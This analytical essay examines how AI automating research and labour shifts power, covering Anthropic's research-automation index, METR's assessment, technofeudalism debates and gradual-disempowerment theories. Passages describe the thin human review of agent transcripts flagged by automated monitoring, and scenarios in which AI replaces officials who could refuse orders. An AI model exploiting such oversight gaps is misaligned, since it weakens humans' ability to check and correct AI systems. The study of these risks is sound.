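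Unions can offer workers only limited protection when companies can move the work elsewhere. In 2024 Scale AI shut workers in Kenya and several other countries out of its labelling platform, Remotasks, at short notice. According to *Wired*, more than 200 contractors who rated answers for Google's AI lost their jobs in 2025 during a dispute over pay and conditions, and some believed they had been training an automated system to replace them. Doctors and mathematicians who write difficult examples have more bargaining power because far fewer people can do that work.

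### When AI does the research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index intended to measure how far its models have taken over its own research. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

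According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from Slack messages and other work records and used its own models to rate the work. Those ratings may be generous, and the records can miss the conversation in which a person chose the problem. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is a share of tasks, and a day spent choosing what the next model should learn may matter more than a hundred days of routine coding.

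An outside assessment supports the claim that AI has sped up research, but also finds that people remain in charge. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, conducted interviews and had access to internal data over 11 weeks. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

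Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. The main index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

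Anthropic's own rules set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company announced on 10 November that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

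OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks needed human intervention. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Automation can at first strengthen the people who do what remains. A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows why. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

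1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up tenfold the tasks that take 90% of a process's time, the whole process runs about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the process could run at most 10 times as fast, because people would still need the same time for the remaining 10%. At Anthropic the slow step has been human review of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Reviewers who stopped work would hold up far more code than before, much as railwaymen could hold up the output of many mines. Anthropic could respond by releasing code that nobody had read, or by leaving the review to Claude, which already does some of it.

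The company's study of its own staff, published in October, also suggests that people are still needed. Its agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, though some of that time may come from sessions left open. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, which could leave fewer people learning to do the work without AI. However, Anthropic's total headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

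A strike becomes harder as a developer needs fewer people to keep going. Suppose any 20 of its 100 engineers can run its training, so 81 must refuse to stop it. If AI reduces the number needed to five, 96 must refuse. Close to that share of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, but they had the backing of their chief executive and a job offer from Microsoft. If only six of the 100 engineers knew how to do the remaining work, however, two of those six could stop it by refusing.

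Some of the power that staff lose may pass to the owners of compute. Every agent needs chips, and Anthropic rents most of the chips it uses. In April 2026 its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding shares. The computing costs Anthropic less than it charges customers, but if a cloud company cut off its chips, Anthropic would now lose much of its research workforce as well as its product.

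AI agents can also decline tasks if they have been trained to. But an executive can have agents retrained if they refuse, while an engineer who objects has to be persuaded or replaced. Staff could still refuse to do the retraining, as long as the company needs people for it, but they would also have to know what the agents were doing. In August, Anthropic had around 30,000 agents working at any one time, and its automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human.

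## Profit or rent in theories of the AI economy

Writers disagree about whether AI companies mainly earn profit or rent. A developer whose research depends on AI agents has to keep paying for the chips they run on. Some see this as buying an ordinary service, while others compare the owners of the chips and platforms to feudal lords, who took part of the harvest because they controlled the land.

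Profit comes from organising production, which means buying materials, hiring people to work on them, and selling the result for more than it cost. Rent is what the owner of something scarce gets by controlling access to it, beyond what would have been enough to make him supply it. In *Welcome to Technofeudalism* (2024), the economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis argues that competition can take away profit but not rent. Sony earned large profits from the Walkman until imitators, and eventually Apple's iPod, took its customers. A landlord in a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable, by contrast, gets richer the more his neighbours improve their own buildings.

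### One cloud contract

Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $2.4 billion a year to use a data centre. Most of that isn't rent in this sense, even if the whole sum appears as rent in the lease. The chips cost $4 billion and last four years, which works out at $1 billion a year. Electricity, staff and the building cost another $0.5 billion a year, and investors would have put their money elsewhere if they had expected a return of less than $0.3 billion a year. The cloud company therefore needs $1.8 billion a year to supply the data centre, and the other $0.6 billion is rent.

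Whether the extra $0.6 billion is profit or rent depends on why nobody offers the same capacity for less. If the company built in one year what takes its rivals three, it is earning a profit from organising the work well, and will lose it when the rivals finish. If it has the only spare grid connection in the region, the money is rent until someone else gets one. Both explanations may be true at once, and the bill would look the same whichever applied.

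The company also had to build before it knew whether a tenant would come. If one in four such data centres stood empty, the extra $0.6 billion from each of the other three would roughly cover the $1.8 billion lost on the fourth, leaving no economic rent.

Some of the cloud company's costs may be another company's rent. If Nvidia made the chips and earned its usual gross margin of about 75%, then it kept about $0.75 billion of the $1 billion a year after paying to make them. Part of that paid for designing the chips, and the rest may be rent.

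A real contract is even harder to divide into profit and rent. According to Cecilia Rikap's study for Common Wealth, part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was credit for Microsoft's own cloud, so OpenAI spent that part on Microsoft's computers. Rikap calls cloud companies' income from leasing their machines an infrastructure rent, like a landlord's. The writer Evgeny Morozov instead compares cloud services to the industrial machinery that Siemens sells, according to Durand's *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025).

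### Technofeudalism

Varoufakis believes that capitalism has already ended. In *The Age of Cloud Capital*, he argues that platforms have replaced markets, and that "cloud rent", a payment for access to the platforms, has replaced profit as the main source of power.

Varoufakis's best example is Apple's app store. Apple gave outside developers free tools, and they wrote thousands of apps that worked only on the iPhone. Other phone makers could build a better phone, but they could not attract those developers, who needed the iPhone's users. Apple could then take 30% of the developers' revenue. Varoufakis calls such developers "vassal capitalists" because they own their businesses and may employ people, but could lose most of their customers if the platform removed a link. He calls ordinary users, who write reviews and post videos without pay, "serfs", and argues that the platforms' owners rule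 over both groups.

These owners differ from others in having "cloud capital", which ZNetwork's *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* describes as networked machines that make no goods for sale but give their owners the power to extract rent. Most AI companies don't own cloud capital in this sense. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Varoufakis (2025), in *Cloud Capital vs AI*, argued that a ChatGPT subscription is an ordinary product which a competitor can undercut. Amazon's assistant Alexa, by contrast, takes orders for free, learns what its user likes and recommends things to buy from Amazon, which keeps up to 40% of the price.

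A year later, in *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), Varoufakis predicted that companies selling AI subscriptions would fail unless they started extracting cloud rent. He expects assistants that remember years of a person's life to become so hard to give up that competition between them ends.

The French economist Cédric Durand makes a more limited comparison with feudalism. In *Scouting Capital's Frontiers* (2022), he accepts that today's economy is nothing like one of peasants working small plots, but he sees a resemblance to the lord's levy, which peasants paid because the lord had power over them and not in exchange for anything. Durand regards platforms' income as closer to a toll than to a price, because platforms control how people find each other and do business. More users give a platform more data, which improves the service and attracts more users, so companies invest to gain control.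 He admits that platforms can lose this control, as MySpace did when Facebook overtook it.

Durand's *Techno-féodalisme* (2020) lists four sources of rent. Companies can own patents and copyrights, control infrastructure that others need, or hold data nobody else has. Those whose assets are mostly software and knowledge can also expand more cheaply than the manufacturers they deal with.

### Morozov's reply

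Morozov argues in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) that companies such as Alphabet and Amazon are ordinary capitalists, who must invest to stay ahead of each other, and that no new ruling class has replaced capitalists. A landlord can collect rent without working, but these companies keep investing heavily. Alphabet's spending on research and development rose from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed over a million people.

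Morozov also thinks critics overrate the importance of users' data. Google produces search results, and does so cheaply because it doesn't pay for the web pages it indexes. The music service Spotify had to pay $10 billion for licences between 2006 and 2018. In 2020 Spotify lost $810 million, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. In Morozov's view, the record labels are the rentiers, and Spotify is as much a capitalist company as Ford.

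This comparison fits AI developers well. They trained their models largely on text they had not paid for, as Google built its index from web pages it had not paid for. If AI developers had to buy licences like those Reddit sells, owners of text could collect rent from them as record labels do from Spotify.

Morozov's argument from investment is weaker, because companies can also spend money to obtain rent. For example, a developer might buy land around a planned station and build expensive flats there. The building work is production, but much of the income comes from the location.

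### Intellectual monopoly

In Rikap's theory, rent comes from knowledge. A company that innovates normally earns extra profit until others copy it. Rikap argues that the largest technology companies have made this advantage last by keeping code and data secret and owning the rights to them. Universities, start-ups and customers produce much of the knowledge, but only these few companies can combine it all. She calls them intellectual monopolies, which rule by planning what others research and produce.

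Microsoft's work with OpenAI shows how this can happen. OpenAI needed unusually large systems for training, so Microsoft improved its cloud to provide them, then sold the improved system to other customers as a standard service. Those customers pay to use the system without seeing how it works, so they don't learn to build their own. Rikap calls start-ups "endless rent payers", though she accepts that larger customers can look for alternatives.

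She also argues that the price of cloud software is mostly rent, because selling one more copy costs almost nothing. But she leaves out the cost of writing the software. If a program costs $100 million to write and a million customers pay $110 each, nearly all of the $110 is above the cost of an extra copy. After covering the cost of writing the program, the company has only $10 million left, which may be no more than its investors would have earned elsewhere.

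### AI as a general condition of production

Marx used the term "general conditions of production" for things that business as a whole relies on, such as railways. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI could become one of them. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, reports that they call it the "means of cognition". Once most companies rely on AI, they have to organise their work around it, much as factories did with electricity. Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues expect this to make capital far less dependent on workers.

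In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie, Dyer-Witheford says that a few giant companies direct the development of AI with help from governments. But the title of the book *Inhuman Power* refers to the market, to which even those companies are subject. On this view, replacing a company's owners would change little if the new ones still had to automate faster than their competitors.

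### Ordinary market power

A mainstream economist might reply that cloud rent needs no new name, because the same money can be both a monopoly margin and a rent. *A new feudalism?* (Vistesen, 2024) explains cloud rent by contrasting it with the margin of a textbook monopolist, who charges more than it costs to supply one more unit. But if Apple takes $3 from the sale of a $10 app and spends 50 cents on hosting and payment processing, the other $2.50 fits both descriptions.

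Textbook theory also explains how large the margin will be. In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner measured monopoly power as price minus the cost of an extra unit, divided by price. For a company that maximises its profit, this ratio equals 1 divided by the percentage of unit sales it would lose if it raised the price by 1%. If Nvidia's gross margin of 75% is a fair approximation of this ratio, a 1% price rise would reduce its unit sales by about 1.3%. If better substitutes raised that loss to 4%, its most profitable margin would be 25%.

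Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who defended large companies, thought monopoly profits were useful because they pay for research until the monopolist grows complacent, according to the summary in *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (Varoufakis, 2025). Varoufakis calls this a fantasy, but his example of Sony and Apple follows the pattern Schumpeter described.

The textbook account usually takes what customers want as given, so it leaves out Varoufakis's worry about assistants that change what people want. A customer may pay a perfectly competitive price for something an assistant has persuaded them to want.

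### The accounts compared with 2025 and 2026

None of these writers gave a full set of forecasts, so the entries in the table are inferences from the mechanism each account proposes.

| Account | Investment | Competition | Prices | The state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varoufakis and Durand | Heavy where it extends control, weak elsewhere | Users and businesses can't leave | High charges for access | Companies take over some of its functions |
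| Morozov | Heavy, because firms that stop fall behind | Fierce | Falling where rivals meet | Supports its companies and uses them |
| Rikap | Heavy among a few leaders | Many start-ups under stable leaders | High where knowledge stays secret | Relies on the leaders' technology |
| *Inhuman Power* | Heavy until AI is everywhere | A few giants | Low enough for general use | Helps fund AI for security |
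| Market power | Wherever firms expect a return | Depends on the cost of entry | High where substitutes are poor | May protect or limit monopolies |

In August 2025 Morozov pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Capital spending on AI has since risen much further. Companies that invest this much are not idle landlords, but Durand replies that feudal lords also spent heavily on castles and wars to outdo each other. He thinks the spending comes at the expense of the rest of the economy. In the United States, Britain and the euro area, private investment net of depreciation fell after 2008 and had not recovered by 2024, and productivity growth has been slowing since the mid-1990s.

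Durand's figures don't establish that technology companies caused the slowdown. Productivity growth began to fall before Google existed, and the investment figures end before most of the AI boom. Net investment is also a misleading measure for equipment that wears out quickly. If a company spends $100 billion every year on chips that last five years, then by the fifth year its chips are losing $100 billion in value a year, so its net investment is zero. Durand himself lists other possible causes of the slowdown, including inequality and government budgets. Another problem is that his castle argument makes both high and low investment compatible with technofeudalism.

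The rapid turnover among the leading models supports Morozov and the market-power account. It counts against Rikap, because so many developers could hardly have caught up with GPT-4 so quickly if secrecy protected knowledge as well as she believes. She can answer that most of them still rent computers from the same few companies. Varoufakis had already classed chatbots as ordinary products, so competition among them is consistent with his theory.

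Falling prices alone don't show that competition has limited rents, because costs can fall faster. If OpenAI's 92% price cut lowered the price of a given amount of text from $10 to 80 cents while the cost fell from $8 to 20 cents, its margin would have risen from 20% to 75%. Reports in 2024 that the leading labs barely covered their running costs are better evidence that competition had kept rents low.

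Varoufakis's prediction about subscriptions has not yet been settled. High valuations of AI companies can't refute it, because he regards them as part of a bubble. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, which is at least a step towards the kind of business he expected.

Varoufakis was less reliable on prices in shops. He wrote in his 2026 essay that the grocery service Instacart uses AI to charge each customer as much as possible, and that every major American retailer now copies it. But Instacart had already announced in December 2025 that it would end the tests that showed customers different prices for the same item.

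Nvidia is the hardest case for technofeudalism to explain. Its margins have stayed high for several years, yet it mostly sells chips, which are ordinary goods, and it can sell them without changing anyone's behaviour. Varoufakis correctly expected Nvidia to survive DeepSeek's arrival, but in his theory platforms hold the most power. Rikap's account fits better because Nvidia keeps the designs and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC. The market-power account also fits because buyers have few good substitutes. Morozov would expect competition to reduce Nvidia's margins, and Google's and Amazon's own chips may yet do so.

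Relations with the state are harder to use as a test, because every account except the textbook one leads us to expect close ties. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two interpretations of the technology executives who stood beside Donald Trump at his inauguration. Either they had come to shape policy for their own benefit, or the Republican Party had brought them under control and they were there to show deference. Durand cites Palantir's growing number of government contracts and the executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI who joined a military advisory body while keeping their jobs. Morozov had also cited Palantir, as evidence that the American state and its technology companies strengthen each other.

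A better test is a case where companies and the state want different things. The export controls on Nvidia's chips are one, since they let the American government overrule the company with the highest margins in the industry. Durand's claim that companies are taking over the state doesn't explain this well. He makes an exception for China, where he thinks the Communist Party remains in control.

The central claim of *Inhuman Power* is about labour, so margins and capital spending can't settle it. A bank might pay its AI supplier a very high rent and still need all its staff, or get AI almost for free and dismiss most of them. In the second case, employees would lose their power to stop the bank's work even though the supplier earned little.

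## Political power when AI replaces labour

If AI replaced most of a country's workers, its citizens might lose much of their power over the government as well as over their employers.

According to this argument, rulers have shared power with ordinary people largely because they needed people's taxes, work and military service. Advanced AI could remove that need. Governments could tax data centres instead of wages, run their offices with software and send autonomous weapons instead of troops. Most income would go to the owners of capital, meaning the machines, buildings, software and other non-labour inputs to production. Rulers and owners would then have less reason to share power with everyone else.

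These changes might not arrive together. Software could replace tax inspectors long before robots can replace soldiers, and in the meantime the government would still depend on its army.

### Why rulers shared power

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European states grew by preparing for war. Wars took money and men, and rulers had to get both from people who were reluctant to give them up. Merchants could hide their money or move it abroad, so a king often raised more by negotiating with an assembly than by seizing property. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but recalled it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. From the 1790s, states also raised mass armies from their own populations. This gave ordinary men bargaining power, and over the following century many of them gained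 schools, pensions and the vote.

Tilly thought that a ruler's needs gave people bargaining power only where they could refuse to meet them. The Russian tsars also needed taxes and soldiers, but they had few rich cities to negotiate with, and landlords helped them force both out of the serfs.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the threat of revolution in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). An elite that fears revolution can offer people money, but people know that the payments may stop once the threat has passed. The right to vote is harder to take back, so offering it is a more believable promise.

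Suppose a revolt would leave each poor person with 50 a year, after the damage. The elite normally leaves them 20, but pays them 60 in any year when they are organised enough to revolt. If that happens in one year out of five, they can expect an average of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 28 a year, so they do better to revolt while they can. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, provided that democracy would bring them at least 50 a year. If the poor were always organised, the elite would have to pay them 60 every year and could keep the vote to itself. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why imperial Germany, with its strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became democratic. But if AI-run police made revolt hopeless, the elite could keep paying the poor 20 forever.

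The two accounts differ on when citizens would lose power. Tilly's account implies that their power would weaken as soon as AI replaced them as the source of taxes and soldiers. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, unemployed citizens could still win concessions as long as they could threaten a revolt.

Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, adds that employers came to support public education because they wanted skilled workers. In his view, elites accept democracy when they would lose more by suppressing their opponents than by tolerating them. AI could make suppression more attractive by increasing inequality, which would give the rich more to lose from an election, and by automating surveillance, which would make opponents easier to suppress.

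### Four versions of the argument

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a country that gets its income from AI to one that gets its income from oil. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, and then to replace people at each higher level until some firms have no employees. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies would earn nothing extra by educating its citizens. They argue that somebody must still have a reason to pay for the school, even if, as many people say, parents will always want human teachers.

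Drago and Laine would take it as evidence that the curse had begun if rich countries' sources of government revenue came to look like those of oil states. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplied about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over governments and markets without anyone trying to take power. People influence both deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and without meaning to, because neither can function without their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. A ministry may automate an office only to save money, but doing so also removes officials who could have questioned an order or refused to carry it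 out.

Kulveit and colleagues think the owners of AI might not stay in charge. Ministers or chief executives who rely on AI for advice, drafting and enforcement may end up approving decisions they can no longer check. Other people might remain prosperous but lose influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

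The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), are more hopeful about democracy but expect extreme inequality. They use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is today, and probably more so, because poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which are of little use to an automated economy. The gap would keep growing if rich people went on saving more than everyone else and investing in private companies that others can't buy into.

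Dean Ball (2026) discusses the same danger in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the essay that opened a new OpenAI blog in August. Giving his own views and not the company's, he argues that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, and that elections could continue after it no longer did. He wants companies, governments and individuals to be able to check each other, but he doesn't want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which anyone can easily harm millions would also be badly balanced. The essay offers principles but doesn't test the historical claim, and Ball works for a company that would be among the most powerful if he is right.

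### How labour's share of income could fall

How much of the income would go to owners depends largely on how easily capital can take the place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, companies use about σ% more capital per worker. The standard formula, called the constant-elasticity production function, is

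Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight of capital in production. If companies compete and pay for each input what the last unit of it adds to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's is 40/60, or 0.67. Capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, ρ is 1/3, so the ratio is multiplied by 100^(1/3), or 4.64. It rises to 3.09, which leaves labour with 1/(1 + 3.09), or about 24% of income. With an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is −0.43 and the ratio falls to 0.09, so labour's share rises to about 92%.

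The same formula gives wages, owners' total income, and the output that a general strike would stop. In every row of the table, capital per worker has grown a hundredfold, and the changes are relative to the start.

| Elasticity | Labour's share | Wages | Total income of owners | Output lost if everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 92% | 4.1 times | 0.57 times | All |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | All |
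| 1.5 | 24% | 6.0 times | 28 times | 57% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.5% | Unchanged | 100 times | 1.5% |

At an elasticity of 0.7, capital owners have a hundred times as much capital but earn less from it. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the only wells in a desert and keep digging more until water is almost free. At an elasticity of 1.5, wages rise sixfold while labour's share of income collapses. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds more generally that a technology can lower labour's share and raise wages, or raise labour's share and lower wages. Workers could therefore be much richer but have less economic weight than before.

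The last column matters more for bargaining. With an elasticity of 1.5, workers receive only about a quarter of income, but a general strike would still stop more than half of production, so they would have more power than their share of income suggests. If capital could replace workers perfectly, a strike would have little effect on production.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an economist's reply to Trammell and Patel, reports that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour well below 1. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. If AI were like earlier machines, its spread would raise labour's share of income.

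But those estimates describe machines that needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity to rise above 1 once AI and robots can do every job, including building more robots. This is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open when such machines will exist. The pace of growth also matters, because capital per worker would take about 94 years to grow a hundredfold at 5% a year, but less than seven if it doubled every year.

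The formula leaves out two other ways workers could lose. It holds the weight *a* fixed, but AI that takes over people's tasks could increase it and push wages down before much new capital exists. It also assumes competition, so it excludes the rents that a dominant chip or AI company might collect.

### Evidence from oil states

Oil states already show what can happen when a government has a large income that does not depend on most people's work. Political scientists call them "rentier states", and use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly.

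*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with large oil exports relative to their economies tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for other influences such as income and Islam. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm exports, which employ more people and mostly bring income to private producers.

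Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil money may tax people lightly and buy support, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can also afford larger security forces. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the education and city jobs that helped people elsewhere to organise. Ross also reports an objection by the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found little sign that taxes there had led to demands for democracy, even though heavy taxes had caused revolts.

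Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because Saudi Arabia, for example, was already undemocratic before it found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using records that in some cases went back to the nineteenth century. They found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research by Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

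Dunning argues that oil money can calm the rich, because a government funded by oil doesn't need to tax their land and factories. This argument would not easily apply to AI, because the rich would own much of the new source of income.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy only after this change. If they are right, the effect depends on who receives the money, which suggests that AI would have similar effects only where the government managed to tax or own it.

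In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) makes the narrower claim that oil helps authoritarian governments last longer, which seems the safest conclusion from the evidence. This gives less reason to expect that a new source of income would turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

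Norway, the best-known example, was a stable democracy with honest courts and officials before it found oil. Its national fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway has never been a full test of the argument about AI. In Ross's data for the mid-1990s, fuel exports equalled about 13% of Norway's output, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia, 38% in Oman and 46% in Kuwait. Even now, about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the government still needs most people to work and pay tax.

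Some Gulf monarchies have also treated their citizens well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource incomes slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. Oman's sultan had come to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion.

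This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's emphasis on revolt more than Tilly's on taxes, because Omanis received schools and hospitals from a ruler who hardly taxed them. It also means the welfare could end if AI removed the threat of revolt.

Oil-rich rulers still need soldiers, but some have hired them from abroad. Bahrain recruited many of its police from other countries, and in 2011 it put down mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. That same year, Egypt's army, made up largely of Egyptian conscripts, declined to fire on the crowds, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned. This contrast is what we would expect if soldiers are harder to use against crowds that include their relatives, although the two countries differ in many other ways and Egypt's generals had their own reasons for letting Mubarak go.

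### Work that still needs people

If some essential tasks still need people, capital can't fully replace labour, and wages for those tasks could become very high. This is the case in the table where the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Patel accept the reasoning but doubt that such tasks will last, since companies would have a strong incentive to automate the most expensive remaining work.

Even lasting bottlenecks might not protect most citizens. Suppose one worker in twenty does a job that AI can't do. Together, those workers could stop the economy, so labour as a whole would be essential. The other workers would have no such power, and the government could satisfy the few it needed with high pay.

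A country could deliberately create bottlenecks by requiring humans to do the jobs where a refusal to cooperate matters most, such as judging cases, commanding police and authorising attacks. This would cost little compared with keeping people in every factory. Kulveit and colleagues think that rivalry between states would push governments to automate these jobs instead, because an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

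### Votes without bargaining power

Theories about why rulers granted the vote don't show that people will lose it once those reasons disappear. Most pensioners don't work or serve in the army, but in many rich countries they receive a large share of public spending because they vote. In a 1997 article, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, and an automated economy might be much richer than that.

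These comparisons are encouraging, but they come from societies in which people still did the work. Pensioners have children in jobs, and human officials carry out the laws that pensioners vote for. A defeated president leaves office partly because civil servants and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. If AI systems had replaced them, his departure might depend on whose instructions the systems followed. (Whether a small group could exploit this to seize power is a separate question, for a later section.)

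Trammell and Patel think that citizens could keep "real power" without being needed for production, because the ability to destroy things also gives people power. AI may give ordinary people access to more destructive weapons, for example by helping them make dangerous viruses. Trammell and Patel don't recommend blackmail, and they hope societies can find a safer way to give everyone enough power to demand a say, but they don't describe one. A threat to release a virus would endanger other citizens at least as much as the rulers, and it would give any government a good excuse for more surveillance.

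Citizens may act well before they lose their jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster almost unopposed, with each change making the next one worse. In history, people have often organised against new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people expect AI to make them powerless, serious conflict over it could break out while they can still strike, vote and refuse orders.

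This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline, though we can't infer from it who would win. Opponents of AI would also have to agree on what they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and argue that companies enriched by AI would spend some of their money influencing laws and public opinion.

### Taxing capital

As long as citizens control the government, they can tax the owners. Trammell and Patel think taxing them would become easier in one respect, because people would no longer need high pay as a reason to work hard. Many people also see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

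However, the owners could move their investments abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its taxes. She can't easily move a factory, but she can put all her new investment in the other country. She would have twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%. Automated factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that a tax high enough to limit inequality would need agreement among most of the world's governments. A land tax would avoid the problem, since land can't move, but land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

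For now, AI capital is probably less mobile than this suggests. Most new data centres need chips from a few suppliers and a grid connection that can take years to get, so an owner who wants to leave may not be able to move quickly. Governments that control scarce electricity or chips could charge for them.

Some writers want to introduce taxes before workers lose their influence. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and argues that governments will lose the incentive to pass one if they wait. As evidence, it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. The case for acting early conflicts with some economic models. In one by Uwe Thümmel, summarised in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), the best policy is to subsidise robots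 while they are expensive and tax them once they are cheap. But by then, the people who would benefit from the tax might find it harder to get it passed.

### Giving everyone a share

Many proposals would make citizens owners as well as recipients of tax money. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* reports that OpenAI has called for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI also wants taxes to fall more on capital and possibly on automated labour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*.

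*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates that a British fund could collect about 5.2% of national output a year from taxes on robots and digital services and from more domestic computing. That is roughly a seventh of what Britain now raises in tax, so it could not replace the existing system if taxes on wages disappeared. In the model's standard case, AI companies' rents settle at about an eighth of output. They would rise to about a quarter if the companies gained more power over prices as automation spread. This would leave more to tax but also make the companies harder to challenge.

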